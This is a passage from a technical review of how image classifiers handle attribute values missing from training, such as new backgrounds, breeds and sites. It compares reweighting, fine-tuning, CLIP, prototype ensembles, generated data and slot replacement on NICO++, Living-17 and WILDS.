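If one class has 900 images and another has 100, the weights are 0.56 and 5, so both classes contribute equally to the loss. But ImageNetBG has 20,334 training images in each of its nine classes, and Living-17 has 2,340 in each of its 17. Every weight is therefore 1 on both datasets, and the weighted loss is the same as the ordinary average loss used in ERM.

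The results confirm this. ReWeight and two similar methods have exactly the same scores as ERM on both datasets, including the variation between seeds. The two-stage methods also have nothing to balance, so balancing can't have given CRT and ReWeightCRT their small leads. On these datasets, CRT trains a network by ERM and then refits the final layer to data with the same mix of classes.

Yang and colleagues also tested balancing more directly. They split training into two stages, learning the features and fitting the final layer, and balanced one or the other by sampling or by weights. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, by the main type of shift in each dataset.

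| Part that was balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

The last column is weak evidence that balancing slightly harms attribute generalisation. For ImageNetBG and Living-17, the balanced and ordinary versions are the same method, so the column mostly compares ERM with itself. Only the NICO++ scores could reflect a real effect, and they are the least reliable.

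The classes in NICO++ differ in size, so class weights change the training. But if the training set has no bears on rock, for example, weighting the bear class more heavily only increases the influence of images of bears on grass and in water.

Group-based weights have the same limit, although they can strongly affect the remaining groups. A pair with 76 images has only one left for training after 75 go to validation and testing, while the largest pair has 811. Balancing the groups would make that one image count as much as all 811. With attributes known, ReWeight scored 41.9% on NICO++ and ERM scored 37.6%. Weakening the link between classes and contexts might therefore help a little even when pairs are missing, but the difference is again small for such small groups.

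On ImageNetBG, JTT scored 77.0%, no better than ERM, and LfF scored 70.1%. Both methods focus on difficult examples, in LfF's case those that are hard for a biased network. Such methods are not equivalent to ERM on balanced classes, so they had a better chance of improving on it. Some training photographs show animals in unusual places. A network that relies on the background should misclassify these, and giving them extra weight should train it to use the animal instead. Perhaps there were too few such photographs, or the emphasised ones were difficult for other reasons, such as blur. Xiao and colleagues obtained their large gain by changing the training images themselves, so that each class appeared on many more backgrounds.

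### Whether ERM learns good enough features

Kirichenko's work on Waterbirds suggested that ERM learns adequate features and that the final layer causes most of the errors. Yang and colleagues argue that this holds only for some shifts, because retraining the final layer on balanced data helped under spurious correlation and class imbalance but not under attribute imbalance or attribute generalisation.

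This seems to contradict the BREEDS experiments, where last-layer retraining recovered most of the accuracy that a ResNet-50 had lost on Living-17's new subclasses. But Santurkar's team refitted the layer on labelled photographs of those new subclasses, including papillons. CRT refits it on the training data, and DFR on validation data that, for Living-17, apparently also come from the source subclasses.

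If all the training dogs have both a long muzzle and drooping ears, refitting the layer on more dogs of the same breeds won't favour the muzzle over the ears, however well balanced the data, but including a few labelled dogs with upright ears would.

Two-stage methods would therefore be expected to fail on new attribute values even if ERM's features were perfect, so their failure is weak evidence against those features. The BREEDS result is better evidence, because there the final layer had the information it needed. Better features could still help. If they left out the ears, the final layer couldn't rely on the ears, and no target labels would be needed.

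The gap in training quality also limits the comparison. The Living-17 network in the 2023 study was half as accurate as the one from BREEDS, so its features may really have been worse.

### A later paper that leaves out the fourth type

In *Mind the GAP*, Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adopt Yang and colleagues' classification of shifts but leave out attribute generalisation, listing only spurious correlations, attribute shift and class shift. They present these as the shifts that occur in their own test datasets, which include CelebA and MultiNLI. Every group in those two datasets has training examples, so the omission is reasonable for their purposes. One paper's omission doesn't show that the field as a whole has dropped attribute generalisation.

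Their method illustrates why the fourth type is awkward to include. They first train a network by ERM, then train all of it or only the final layer again, favouring parameters that do well on a small dataset with recorded groups. In that dataset, each group $g$ gets a weight in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{|\mathcal{D}|}{|\mathcal{D}^g|}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of examples, $|\mathcal{D}^g|$ is the number from group $g$, and $\gamma$ is at least 1. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show blond men and $\gamma$ is 1, that group's value is 100. With one such photograph it is 1,000. With none, the formula divides by zero, so the method needs at least one labelled example from every group that it is meant to protect.

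## Pretraining, diverse classifiers and generated data as remedies

Reweighting the training images cannot add a background or breed that they lack. Other remedies bring in outside data, such as photographs used for pretraining, pictures from an image generator, or information from another model about which part of a photograph matters. These remedies can raise accuracy on cows in snow for two reasons. The network may have learned to rely on the animal, in which case it should also handle other new backgrounds. Or the outside data may have included snow, so snow is no longer an unseen value and the higher accuracy is little evidence of how well the network would do on backgrounds that are still unseen.

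### Larger pretraining sets

In their 2023 comparison, Yang and colleagues also varied the pretraining images. They trained a ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, with ERM on NICO++ without recorded attributes. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3% after pretraining on the standard thousand ImageNet classes. This rose to 50.0% with either ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, or SWAG, which trains on billions of Instagram photographs and their hashtags.

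The worst group in NICO++ probably has only a few test images, though. If it has six, these two scores differ by one photograph. The direction of the change is plausible, since pretraining also ranked highest overall in Wiles and colleagues' experiments, but its size is very uncertain.

A larger pretraining set contains more animals on more backgrounds, which could help the network learn to identify the animal regardless of background. It is also more likely to contain the combinations that NICO++ leaves out of training. Su and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations by testing on subclasses that were absent from the pretraining images. In that test, pretraining narrowed the accuracy gap by only about 2 points. They used one network and the smaller ImageNet, so larger collections might help more, but the result is evidence that pretraining helps less when the pretraining images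 don't include the test subclasses.

### Fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

The benefit of pretraining also depends on how developers adapt the network to the task. Linear probing keeps the features fixed and fits only a new final layer, while fine-tuning continues to train the whole network. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that fine-tuning can improve accuracy on the source while reducing it on the target.

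A small example shows how. Suppose a pretrained network computes one feature from two cues, and a final weight $v$ turns it into a score for "dog":

$$h = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2, \qquad \text{score} = v h.$$

Pretraining has given both cues a weight of 1, and the right score for a dog with either trait is 1. None of the breeds in the new task's training images has the second trait, so $x_2$ is always 0. For a squared-error loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(vh - t)^2$ with target $t$, the gradients are

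$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = (vh - t)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_1} = (vh - t)\,v x_1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_2} = (vh - t)\,v x_2 = 0.$$

If $v$ starts at 0.2, the scores are too low, and fine-tuning raises $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 1. With small steps, they end at $v = 0.79$ and $b_1 = 1.26$. The training dogs now get the right score, but $b_2$ is still 1, so a new breed with only the second trait scores 0.79. Linear probing would have changed only $v$, moving it to 1, and each trait would score 1.

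Kumar and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer linear networks and proposed fitting the final layer first, then fine-tuning the whole network. Once the final layer is fitted, the errors are small, so fine-tuning barely changes the features. They tested this method on ten distribution shifts, including Living-17 and Entity-30. On average, ordinary fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate than linear probing on the source data and 7 points less accurate on the shifted data. The two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on the source data and 10 points on the shifted data.

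For the BREEDS tasks, however, the networks had already trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, which include the target subclasses. Careful fine-tuning preserved what a network had learned about papillons during pretraining, so the results do not show that it could have classified papillons without having seen any.

In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) deliberately included target images in pretraining. They pretrained networks on unlabelled source and target images together, then fine-tuned them on labelled source images. The pretraining was contrastive, meaning it trained the networks to give similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph and dissimilar features to different photographs. On tests that included BREEDS tasks, this approach was competitive with methods designed to make source and target features match, even though its own features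 kept source and target images apart.

Their explanation depends on how easily alterations such as cropping and recolouring make two images resemble each other. For a Pekinese from the source, let $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ be its chances of resembling a target dog, a source cat and a target cat, respectively. In a simplified model, a classifier trained on the source also works on the target if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both larger than $\gamma$. The features then represent "dog or cat" and "source or target" along separate directions, and the classifier needs only the first. As with the label propagation theory of Cai and colleagues, the result applies only to new subclasses whose photographs are available before the test.

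### CLIP on held-out domains

CLIP can classify images without any training on the task. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and the text half of the model turns it into a list of numbers $u_y$. The image half turns the photograph into a list $z$ of the same length, and the probability of each class is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\langle u_y, z\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{c}\exp(\langle u_c, z\rangle/\tau)}.$$

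The brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is high when two lists point in the same direction. $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best match. This use of CLIP is called zero-shot classification because the task supplies no training images.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble*, compared zero-shot CLIP with versions adapted to labelled source images. They left each domain out of training in turn and tested on it. The table gives average accuracy for CLIP with ViT-B/16. ERM is ordinary fine-tuning, and SRE is their own method.

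| Dataset | What differs between domains | Zero-shot | ERM | SRE |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PACS | Style, such as photograph or sketch | 96.1% | 92.9% | 97.0% |
| VLCS | The collection an image comes from | 82.5% | 81.4% | 83.7% |
| OfficeHome | Style and viewpoint | 82.1% | 78.9% | 86.1% |
| DomainNet | Style | 57.5% | 56.1% | 61.8% |
| TerraIncognita | Location of the camera trap | 33.9% | 53.6% | 60.8% |

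Ordinary fine-tuning was less accurate than no further training on four of the five datasets, as one would expect if fine-tuning distorts useful features. Wang and colleagues copied most of the competing results from earlier papers, so differences of a point or two may only reflect how each team trained its models.

SRE keeps CLIP's own weights and trains a small additional network in three stages:

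1. It makes a copy of each source image with altered colours, some blur or no colour at all. The animal stays in the same place.
2. CLIP processes each image once, and the additional network uses the result to calculate corrections to CLIP's attention layers, where the parts of an image exchange information. CLIP then processes the image again with these corrections. Training rewards the right label for both the original and the altered copy.
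3. SRE averages the additional network's weights over training, but includes only the steps at which CLIP's attention falls on similar regions in the original and the copy.

On TerraIncognita, which uses Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photographs, the additional network alone raised accuracy from 33.9% to 54.3%. Altered copies brought it to 59.8% and selective averaging to 60.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from labelled photographs taken at other locations. Training on only one location and testing on the other three gave a lower average accuracy, 47.3%, though a single location also supplies fewer photographs.

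The altered copies encourage the network to recognise the same animal despite changes in colour and sharpness, but Wang and colleagues chose those changes in advance. When they added more kinds of alteration, accuracy rose slightly on VLCS and fell on TerraIncognita, so a wider range of artificial changes did not necessarily prepare the model for new camera locations.

### What "unseen" means after web-scale pretraining

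Cartoons are not new to CLIP even when they are left out of the training images, because CLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned images from the web. Its zero-shot accuracy on the cartoons in PACS was 99.1%. On DomainNet, which has the same classes in every style, it scored 83.4% on photographs, 71.2% on clip art and 63.2% on sketches, but only 14.0% on "quickdraw" images (hasty doodles). SRE raised this only to 18.9%. The web has plenty of photographs and clip art, so this pattern is consistent with CLIP doing best on familiar styles. But doodles also contain less information, and people would misidentify some of them too.

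Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the role of familiarity in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They filtered LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained new CLIP models on the filtered sets. A significant part of CLIP's usual accuracy on drawings turned out to depend on training images in the same style as the test images. If that accuracy had come from a general ability to recognise objects in any style, a model trained only on photographs should have kept most of it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training gives an illusion of generalising to new domains.

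A strict test would therefore have to exclude an attribute value from pretraining as well. Writing $p_{\text{pre}}$ for the distribution of the pretraining images, it would need

$$p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\text{pre}}(a \mid y) = 0.$$

Even this condition may be too weak, because pretraining images of other animals on snow could teach a network what snow looks like. It is also hard to check, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, and checking a public collection would mean searching hundreds of millions of pictures for cows on snow.

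Someone who only wants a working classifier may not care where its knowledge comes from, as long as the pretraining images cover the conditions in which it will operate. The source matters when those conditions are unusual. Even the largest version of CLIP that Wang and colleagues tested, a ViT-L/14, reached only 43.7% on the camera-trap images of TerraIncognita without training on the task. Scans from a new type of medical scanner could be similarly rare on the web, and high accuracy on cartoons would be poor evidence of how well a model will classify them.

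### An ensemble of diverse classifiers

Diverse Prototypical Ensembles (DPE), a method from To and colleagues, leaves the features unchanged and changes how the network uses them. An ordinary final layer may give most of its weight to one cue that works well in training. DPE replaces that layer with 15 classifiers and encourages each to use different information. To and colleagues argue that if one decision rule fails on a group, others are likely to succeed.

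Each classifier represents a class by a prototype, a point in the feature space, and favours the class whose prototype is closest to the image's features $f(x)$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(-D(f(x), p^{(y)})\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(-D(f(x), p^{(k)})\big)}, \qquad D(u,p) = |s|\,\left\lVert \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert} - \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert}\right\rVert.$$

Both points are scaled to length one, so the distance $D$ depends only on their directions. The multiplier $s$ is learned. DPE averages the probabilities from all 15 classifiers and chooses the class with the highest average.

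Training starts with ERM on the ordinary training set. To and colleagues then freeze the features and fit the classifiers one after another on validation images. Each classifier gets its own random sample with equal numbers from every class. When they fit the $n$th classifier, they hold the earlier prototypes fixed and add a penalty to its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPS}} = \sum_{k}\sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\big|\langle p_i^{(k)}, p_j^{(k)}\rangle\big|}{n\,d}.$$

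Here $p_i^{(k)}$ is classifier $i$'s prototype for class $k$, and $d$ is the number of features. The product in the numerator is zero when two prototypes are at right angles, so the penalty pushes the new prototype for "dog" away from the direction of the earlier ones.

The earlier example of dogs with at least two of three traits shows how this could help. Suppose one classifier relies on the muzzle, another on the ears and a third on the tail. A new breed with a long muzzle, upright ears and a curled tail might get probabilities for "dog" of 0.96, 0.04 and 0.96. Their average is 0.65, so the ensemble is right even though the ears are misleading. With only the first two classifiers, the average would be 0.50. Averaging does not identify the misleading cue. It helps if enough of the classifiers happen to use cues that still work, but it would not help if most of them used different aspects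 of the background.

To and colleagues tested DPE with two versions of a pretrained ResNet-50. The stronger version was trained for longer, with more random cropping and flipping of the images. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for NICO++ and on the worst class for the other two datasets, without recorded attributes.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with DPE | Stronger ERM | Stronger ERM with DPE |
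|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 87.9 ± 0.6 | 86.4 ± 0.8 | 88.1 ± 0.7 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 33.3 ± 0.0 | 50.0 ± 0.0 |
| Living-17 | 48.0 ± 1.5 | 54.0 ± 4.0 | 53.3 ± 0.9 | 63.0 ± 1.7 |

DPE improved every score in the table, but on ImageNetBG a simpler remedy, better ordinary training, added 9.6 points by itself. That was more than any method in the 2023 comparison had gained. Adding DPE to the better-trained network gained only 1.7 more points, about eight of the 450 test images in the worst class. With the weaker features, DPE added 11.1 points and reached almost the same final score. On this dataset, it seems DPE can make up for poor training but adds little to a well-trained network.

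The extra validation images probably do not explain the large gain with the weaker features, since DFR uses them too and did worse than ERM on this dataset. To and colleagues also found that their prototypes did much better than an ensemble of the same number of linear classifiers on both ImageNetBG and Living-17.

On NICO++, DPE has the same advantage as DFR, because it learns from validation images of the combinations that are missing from training. The tiny worst group is a problem here too, since every run scored exactly 50.0% on it and the linear ensemble scored 0%.

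Living-17 provides better evidence. Its training and validation sets together contain 2,600 images per class, exactly the total for two ImageNet subclasses of 1,300 images each, so the validation images evidently come from the source subclasses. DPE therefore had no labelled examples of the target subclasses, yet it still gained 9.7 points with the stronger network. But if the ResNet-50's pretraining included those subclasses, the diverse classifiers may only have made better use of features the network had already learned from them. Repeating the test with features trained from random weights would show whether diversity also helps with subclasses that are new to the whole system.

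To and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally explain why diverse prototypes improve worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, they asked ChatGPT to describe the images closest to each prototype, and its descriptions included recurring habitats and poses. This is consistent with different prototypes representing different groups, but Waterbirds has no groups missing from training. Their study of ensemble size likewise used four datasets in which attribute generalisation is not the main difficulty. The average gain over a single prototype per class was 2.4% with five prototypes and 3.7% with fifteen, after which it stopped growing. DPE's accuracy was more sensitive to its settings on Living-17 than on the other two datasets they checked.

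### Generated images for missing groups

If the training data contain no cats on rocks, a developer could use an image generator to make some. In *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) point out that a simple prompt tends to produce a large, central object in a plain scene, unlike the pictures in the original dataset. Their method, DecoupleGen, starts from a real training photograph and changes its context.

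For each photograph, they adapt a diffusion model called Stable Diffusion. The adaptation teaches it two new words, one for the animal in that particular photograph and one for its surroundings. Given a mask $M_m$ that marks the region belonging to word $V_m$, the main loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon \odot M_m - \epsilon_\theta(z,t,V_m)\odot M_m \big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the image, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of it, $z$ is the noisy image and $t$ sets the amount of noise. The symbol $\odot$ restricts the comparison to the marked region. A second term ties each word to its own region, so that the word for a cat does not also come to mean the sofa under it. Liang and colleagues then keep the learned word for the animal and replace the word for the surroundings with the name of another context, such as "rock".

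They tested the method on a dataset with 60 classes and six contexts. They call it NICO, but these numbers and the baseline score match the version of NICO++ that Yang and colleagues prepared. They added enough generated images to balance all the groups, 229,000 in total. That is what it would take to bring each of the 360 groups up to 811 images, the size of the largest one:

$$360 \times 811 - 62{,}657 \approx 229{,}000.$$

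The training set had 62,657 real images, so a group with no real photographs would have received about 811 generated ones. The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Added images | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 85.3 ± 0.3 | 35.0 ± 4.1 |
| 229,000 from simple text requests | 85.2 ± 0.1 | 33.5 ± 1.1 |
| 229,000 with feedback guidance | 85.3 ± 0.3 | 49.2 ± 1.0 |
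| 229,000 from DecoupleGen | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 49.2 ± 0.7 |

Feedback guidance, an earlier method by Hemmat and colleagues, steers the generator towards images that an existing classifier is uncertain about. DecoupleGen matched its worst-group accuracy and was half a point more accurate overall. Generating as many images for the missing groups with simple text prompts brought no improvement, so adding images for those groups is not enough by itself.

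The gain of 14.2 points over ERM probably slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the method needs the names of the contexts, and ERM with recorded attributes scored 37.6% in the 2023 comparison. Performance on the worst group is also a poor measure on this dataset, so Liang and colleagues looked separately at groups with at least 25 validation images. In these groups, all the generation methods improved on ordinary training and performed about equally well. For single objects, personalised images seem to have no clear advantage over simpler ones on the groups that the dataset can measure reliably.

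Liang and colleagues also tested DecoupleGen on COCO-Stuff, where images contain several objects. They looked at 20 kinds of object that usually appear with a particular companion, such as skis with a person. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks images that contain an object above images that do not. With 96,000 generated images, mean average precision rose from 24.1% to 29.5% for objects without their usual companion and from 64.8% to 66.4% for objects with it. Giving greater weight to the unusual real images had raised the first figure to 28.2% but lowered the second to 59.9%.

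Liang and colleagues calculated a bias score, which divides a model's average predicted probability for an object when its companion is present by the average when it is absent. If the average for skis rises from 0.4 to 0.6 with a person and from 0.2 to 0.3 without one, the model has become better at recognising skis, but its bias score is still 2. DecoupleGen improved the score for only 3 of the 14 classes they examined, and most of the others barely changed. An older method that separates the features of objects and contexts improved 8 of the 14, but it was slightly less accurate on average for those classes.

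DecoupleGen thus appears to work mainly by adding more combinations to the training data. It needs a list of contexts to generate and a generator that can already depict them. The generator can also introduce new correlations. In the generated images for COCO-Stuff, wine glasses appeared with people less often but with dining tables more often. The method also takes considerable computation, because the generator must be adapted separately to each photograph. Each adaptation takes at least 200 training steps, which comes to more than 12 million steps for the 62,657 photographs in this version of NICO++.

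### Replacing the irrelevant parts of an image

Generating pictures of cats on rocks makes the surroundings uninformative, but it takes a lot of computation. *Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) makes the surroundings uninformative without generating pictures, by exchanging parts of the training images' features. A pretrained network divides each photograph into seven regions and summarises each region as a list of numbers, called a slot. Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, ranks the regions by how useful they are for the task. It receives a description of the task but not the photograph's label. In a photograph of a cat on a sofa, the region containing the cat should rank first.

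During training, the method keeps the first slot and takes the other six from another photograph in the same batch. Writing $z_{i,r}$ for the slot at rank $r$ in image $i$, and $\sigma(i)$ for the randomly chosen other image,

$$\tilde{z}_{i,1} = z_{i,1}, \qquad \tilde{z}_{i,r} = z_{\sigma(i),r} \quad \text{for } r = 2,\dots,7.$$

A small network then learns to predict the unchanged label, "cat", from the cat's slot and six slots from, say, a photograph of a boat. Since the other image is chosen regardless of its class, those six slots no longer carry information about the label. The attribute's ratio in the factorisation from Bayes' theorem becomes 1 for everything those slots contain.

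Feng and colleagues tested this on NICO++ by removing two contexts from every class in the training and validation data and using them as the test set. Each test set has about 20,000 to 35,000 images, so tiny groups are not a problem. The table gives the average of the accuracies in the two held-out contexts. These splits differ from Yang and colleagues' split, so the scores are comparable only with each other.

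| Contexts held out | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Top slots only | Rank2Replace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Autumn and rock | 64.1% | 63.2% | 62.7% | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| Dim light and grass | 62.8% | 61.7% | 62.6% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Outdoors and water | 58.8% | 56.9% | 58.2% | 67.6% | 68.2% |

Rank2Replace improved on ERM by 8 to 9 points in each split. IRM and group DRO did slightly worse than ERM, as in many earlier comparisons. They had only four training contexts, and in theory IRM needs far more when many attributes can vary.

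The simpler method in the "top slots only" column discards the low-ranked slots in both training and testing. It came within 0.6 points of Rank2Replace in every split, though it needs validation data to choose how many slots to keep. Replacing the low-ranked slots was therefore hardly better than deleting them, and most of the gain came from using Qwen3-VL to identify the relevant regions. An unfamiliar background in a deleted slot cannot affect the score, so the remaining errors must have other causes, such as a top slot that contains some background, or dim light that changes the animal's appearance.

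Experiments on NICO++, Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift confirm that the ranking is essential. With the slots in their original order, average accuracy across groups and datasets was 71.7%. Ranking them without replacement raised it to 76.0%, partly because the main object then reached the small network in the same position each time. Adding replacement raised it to 80.4%. When Feng and colleagues ranked the slots at random before replacing them, accuracy fell to 62.2%, because the method then often discarded the object but kept its label.

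The baseline was also rather weak. Ordinary training on whole images, starting from the same pretrained encoder and updating all of it, reached 79.4%, close to the 80.4% of Rank2Replace with a frozen encoder. The difference was larger on the worst groups, at 59.8% against 65.3%. When Feng and colleagues also updated the encoder in Rank2Replace, its scores rose to 81.7% and, on the worst groups, 67.5%.

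Rank2Replace directs a classifier towards core features more than the other remedies do, but it relies on Qwen3-VL, rather than the training labels, to identify them. Treating a cat as relevant to the label "cat" and a rock as irrelevant amounts to choosing the rule that the animal determines the label on every background. A human annotator mostly agreed with Qwen3-VL's choices. In a sample of 180 training images, the annotator found at least one region with clear evidence of the class in 161, and Qwen3-VL had ranked such a region first in 154 of those.

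Qwen3-VL was pretrained on a large scale, so its training data probably included the held-out contexts. In the default version of Rank2Replace, Qwen3-VL also ranks the regions of every test image, which takes 269 milliseconds per image and gives the small network help with the new context. When Qwen3-VL classified the whole images directly, it scored 80.1% across the four datasets, almost the same as Rank2Replace.

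Feng and colleagues also built a version that needs Qwen3-VL only during training. It uses a small transformer that ignores the order of the slots and takes 2.4 milliseconds per image. Replacement raised its average accuracy from 76.7% to 80.7% and its worst-group accuracy from 54.1% to 65.5%. This version is a fairer test of what the small network learned, because no other model locates the animal in the test image.

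The method requires an attribute that can be separated from the object. A rock can be replaced because it occupies its own region of the photograph. But a papillon's ears are part of the dog, and the method keeps them if they are in the top-ranked region. Ranking regions by relevance would not identify which visible traits the dog shares with breeds missing from the training data.

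## How common unseen attributes are in deployment

The value of these remedies depends on how often deployed classifiers receive inputs with attribute values missing from their training data. Yang and colleagues say this shift is more common in real data than the other three types, but they support the claim only by citing the BREEDS paper. In that paper, Santurkar and colleagues call the shift "quite pervasive" because no training set captures the full diversity of the world, so a deployed model is bound to receive something new, such as images taken in unexpected weather or data from a different diagnostic set-up. The argument is sensible, but they did not count how often such inputs occur or compare them with other kinds of shift.

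If anything, the datasets Yang and colleagues chose suggest that unseen attributes are less common than the other shifts they study. They mark attribute generalisation in 3 of their 12 datasets, spurious correlation in 4, and attribute imbalance and class imbalance in 7 each. None of their four medical datasets has attribute generalisation. This is weak evidence about deployment, because researchers often make a test set by splitting one collection at random, so nearly every attribute value in the test set also occurs in training.

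The claim that unseen attribute values are common could mean that most deployments encounter some, or that a large share of inputs have them. Suppose one input in a thousand has a new attribute value. A system that processes 10,000 inputs is almost certain to receive at least one, so nearly every deployment of that size involves unseen values. But even if the system gets all of them wrong, its average accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. The effect on accuracy depends on the share of inputs with new values and how much worse the model does on them.

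### Estimating the share from the training data

Statistics offers a way to estimate the share of future inputs with unseen values using only the training data. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of values that occur exactly once by the number of examples:

$$\text{share of future inputs with an unseen value} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If 300 backgrounds each appear only once in 10,000 training photographs, about 3% of future photographs should have a background that is not in the training set.

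This works because we can remove any photograph from the training set and treat it as a new input. Its background is missing from the other 9,999 photographs only if that background appeared once in the full set. Removing each photograph in turn gives 300 new backgrounds in 10,000 trials.

The algebra is short. Let $p_v$ be the probability that an input has value $v$. The next input has this value, and none of the $n$ training examples do, with probability $p_v(1-p_v)^n$. Adding up over all values gives the expected unseen share $U_n$, and a similar sum gives the expected number of values seen once:

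$$\mathbb{E}[U_n] = \sum_v p_v(1-p_v)^n, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n} = \sum_v p_v(1-p_v)^{n-1}.$$

The two sums differ only in the exponent, which hardly matters when $n$ is large. You don't need to know how many values exist or how common each one is.

The share of inputs with unseen attributes can be large when an attribute has many rare values. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that image and text data typically have this "long tail". Bird photographs, for instance, show many species close up, in foliage or against the sky, and many of these combinations are rare. His numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation.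 By the Good–Turing estimate, about 17% of future inputs would then come from subpopulations absent from the training data. The same calculation gives about 37% with 5,000 examples and 2.4% with 500,000.

Feldman assumes that a learner often cannot infer the label of an unseen subpopulation from the others. With ten equally common classes, a guess is wrong nine times out of ten, so even the best possible learner has an error of about 15% in this example, all of it on unseen subpopulations. A learner that also fails to fit the examples that occur only once would have an error about 7 percentage points higher. In later experiments on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Feldman and Zhang found unusual test images that a model tended to get wrong after they removed one similar image from its training data.

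The assumption about guessing is pessimistic for classes whose members share visible features. Ordinary networks did far better than guessing on the unseen subclasses of BREEDS. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, cautions that it is unclear how well such theoretical settings represent typical datasets. The 17% therefore illustrates what a long tail can do, but it was not measured on a real system.

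The estimate also depends on how finely the attribute is divided. If the only categories of background are "grass", "sand" and "snow", a large dataset will probably contain all three many times, so the estimated share of new backgrounds will be zero. If every patch of grass counts as a separate background, nearly all future photographs will have a new one. Both estimates are valid, but they are useful for forecasting errors only if the categories match the differences that affect the model's predictions, and developers seldom know which differences those are.

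### When an entire site is new

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the training examples. A new hospital or camera site breaks this assumption. Suppose a training set contains 2,000 scans from each of five hospitals. No hospital occurs only once, so the estimated share of future scans from unseen hospitals is zero. That is correct if the classifier is used only in those five hospitals, but if a sixth adopts it, every scan there comes from an unseen hospital.

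One could treat the hospitals, rather than the scans, as the sample. Each of the five hospitals then has a value that occurs once, so the estimate is 100%, which is correct for the next hospital. But this doesn't help predict accuracy, because the new hospital may use a familiar scanner and similar procedures.

Dependence between images causes a milder version of this problem. The camera traps in Beery and colleagues' study took up to five photographs each time an animal triggered them. If a rare lighting condition occurs during one burst, it may appear in five photographs, so a count of values seen once will miss it. Counting bursts instead of photographs would give a better estimate.

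Classifiers are often built specifically for use at new sites. Biologists want to train on photographs from existing cameras and use the model on cameras they install later, and medical developers usually have data from only a few hospitals. In such cases, the share of inputs with unseen attributes depends on where people use the model and cannot be determined from the training data.

### How much accuracy falls at new sites

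Koh and colleagues measured the effect of new sites and sources for the WILDS benchmark. The table shows results on five datasets for models trained by ERM. "Familiar" sites and sources appeared in the training data, and "new" ones did not.

| Dataset | Task | What is new | Measure | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| iWildCam | Identify 182 animal species | Camera sites | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
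| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| GlobalWheat | Locate heads of wheat | Countries | Detection accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Py150 | Complete computer code | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

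A model may score lower at a new site because the task is harder there, not because the site is new. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. For GlobalWheat and RxRx1, Koh and colleagues controlled for this by comparing two models on data from the new sites, one trained on a mixture that included data from those sites and one trained without it. The gaps of 13.7 and 9.9 points are therefore good evidence that a lack of training data from a site lowers accuracy there.

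The two iWildCam scores come from different photographs, but Koh and colleagues divided the dataset's 323 cameras at random, so the new sites should be about as difficult as the old ones. The Camelyon17 result is less certain because its images come from five hospitals and only one serves as the final test. Accuracy at that hospital also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs. The 23-point drop is too large to dismiss, but another hospital might have given a much smaller or larger one.

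Three methods designed for shifts between domains did little to help. On iWildCam, IRM scored 15.1 and group DRO 23.9, both well below ERM's 31.0. CORAL, which makes the features' means and correlations similar across training domains, scored 32.8. On Camelyon17, all three did worse than ERM.

Koh and colleagues state that they chose datasets for WILDS on which performance fell, and they describe others they left out because the drop was small. These numbers therefore show that new sites can cause serious failures, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in deployment.

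### What camera traps reveal about the cause

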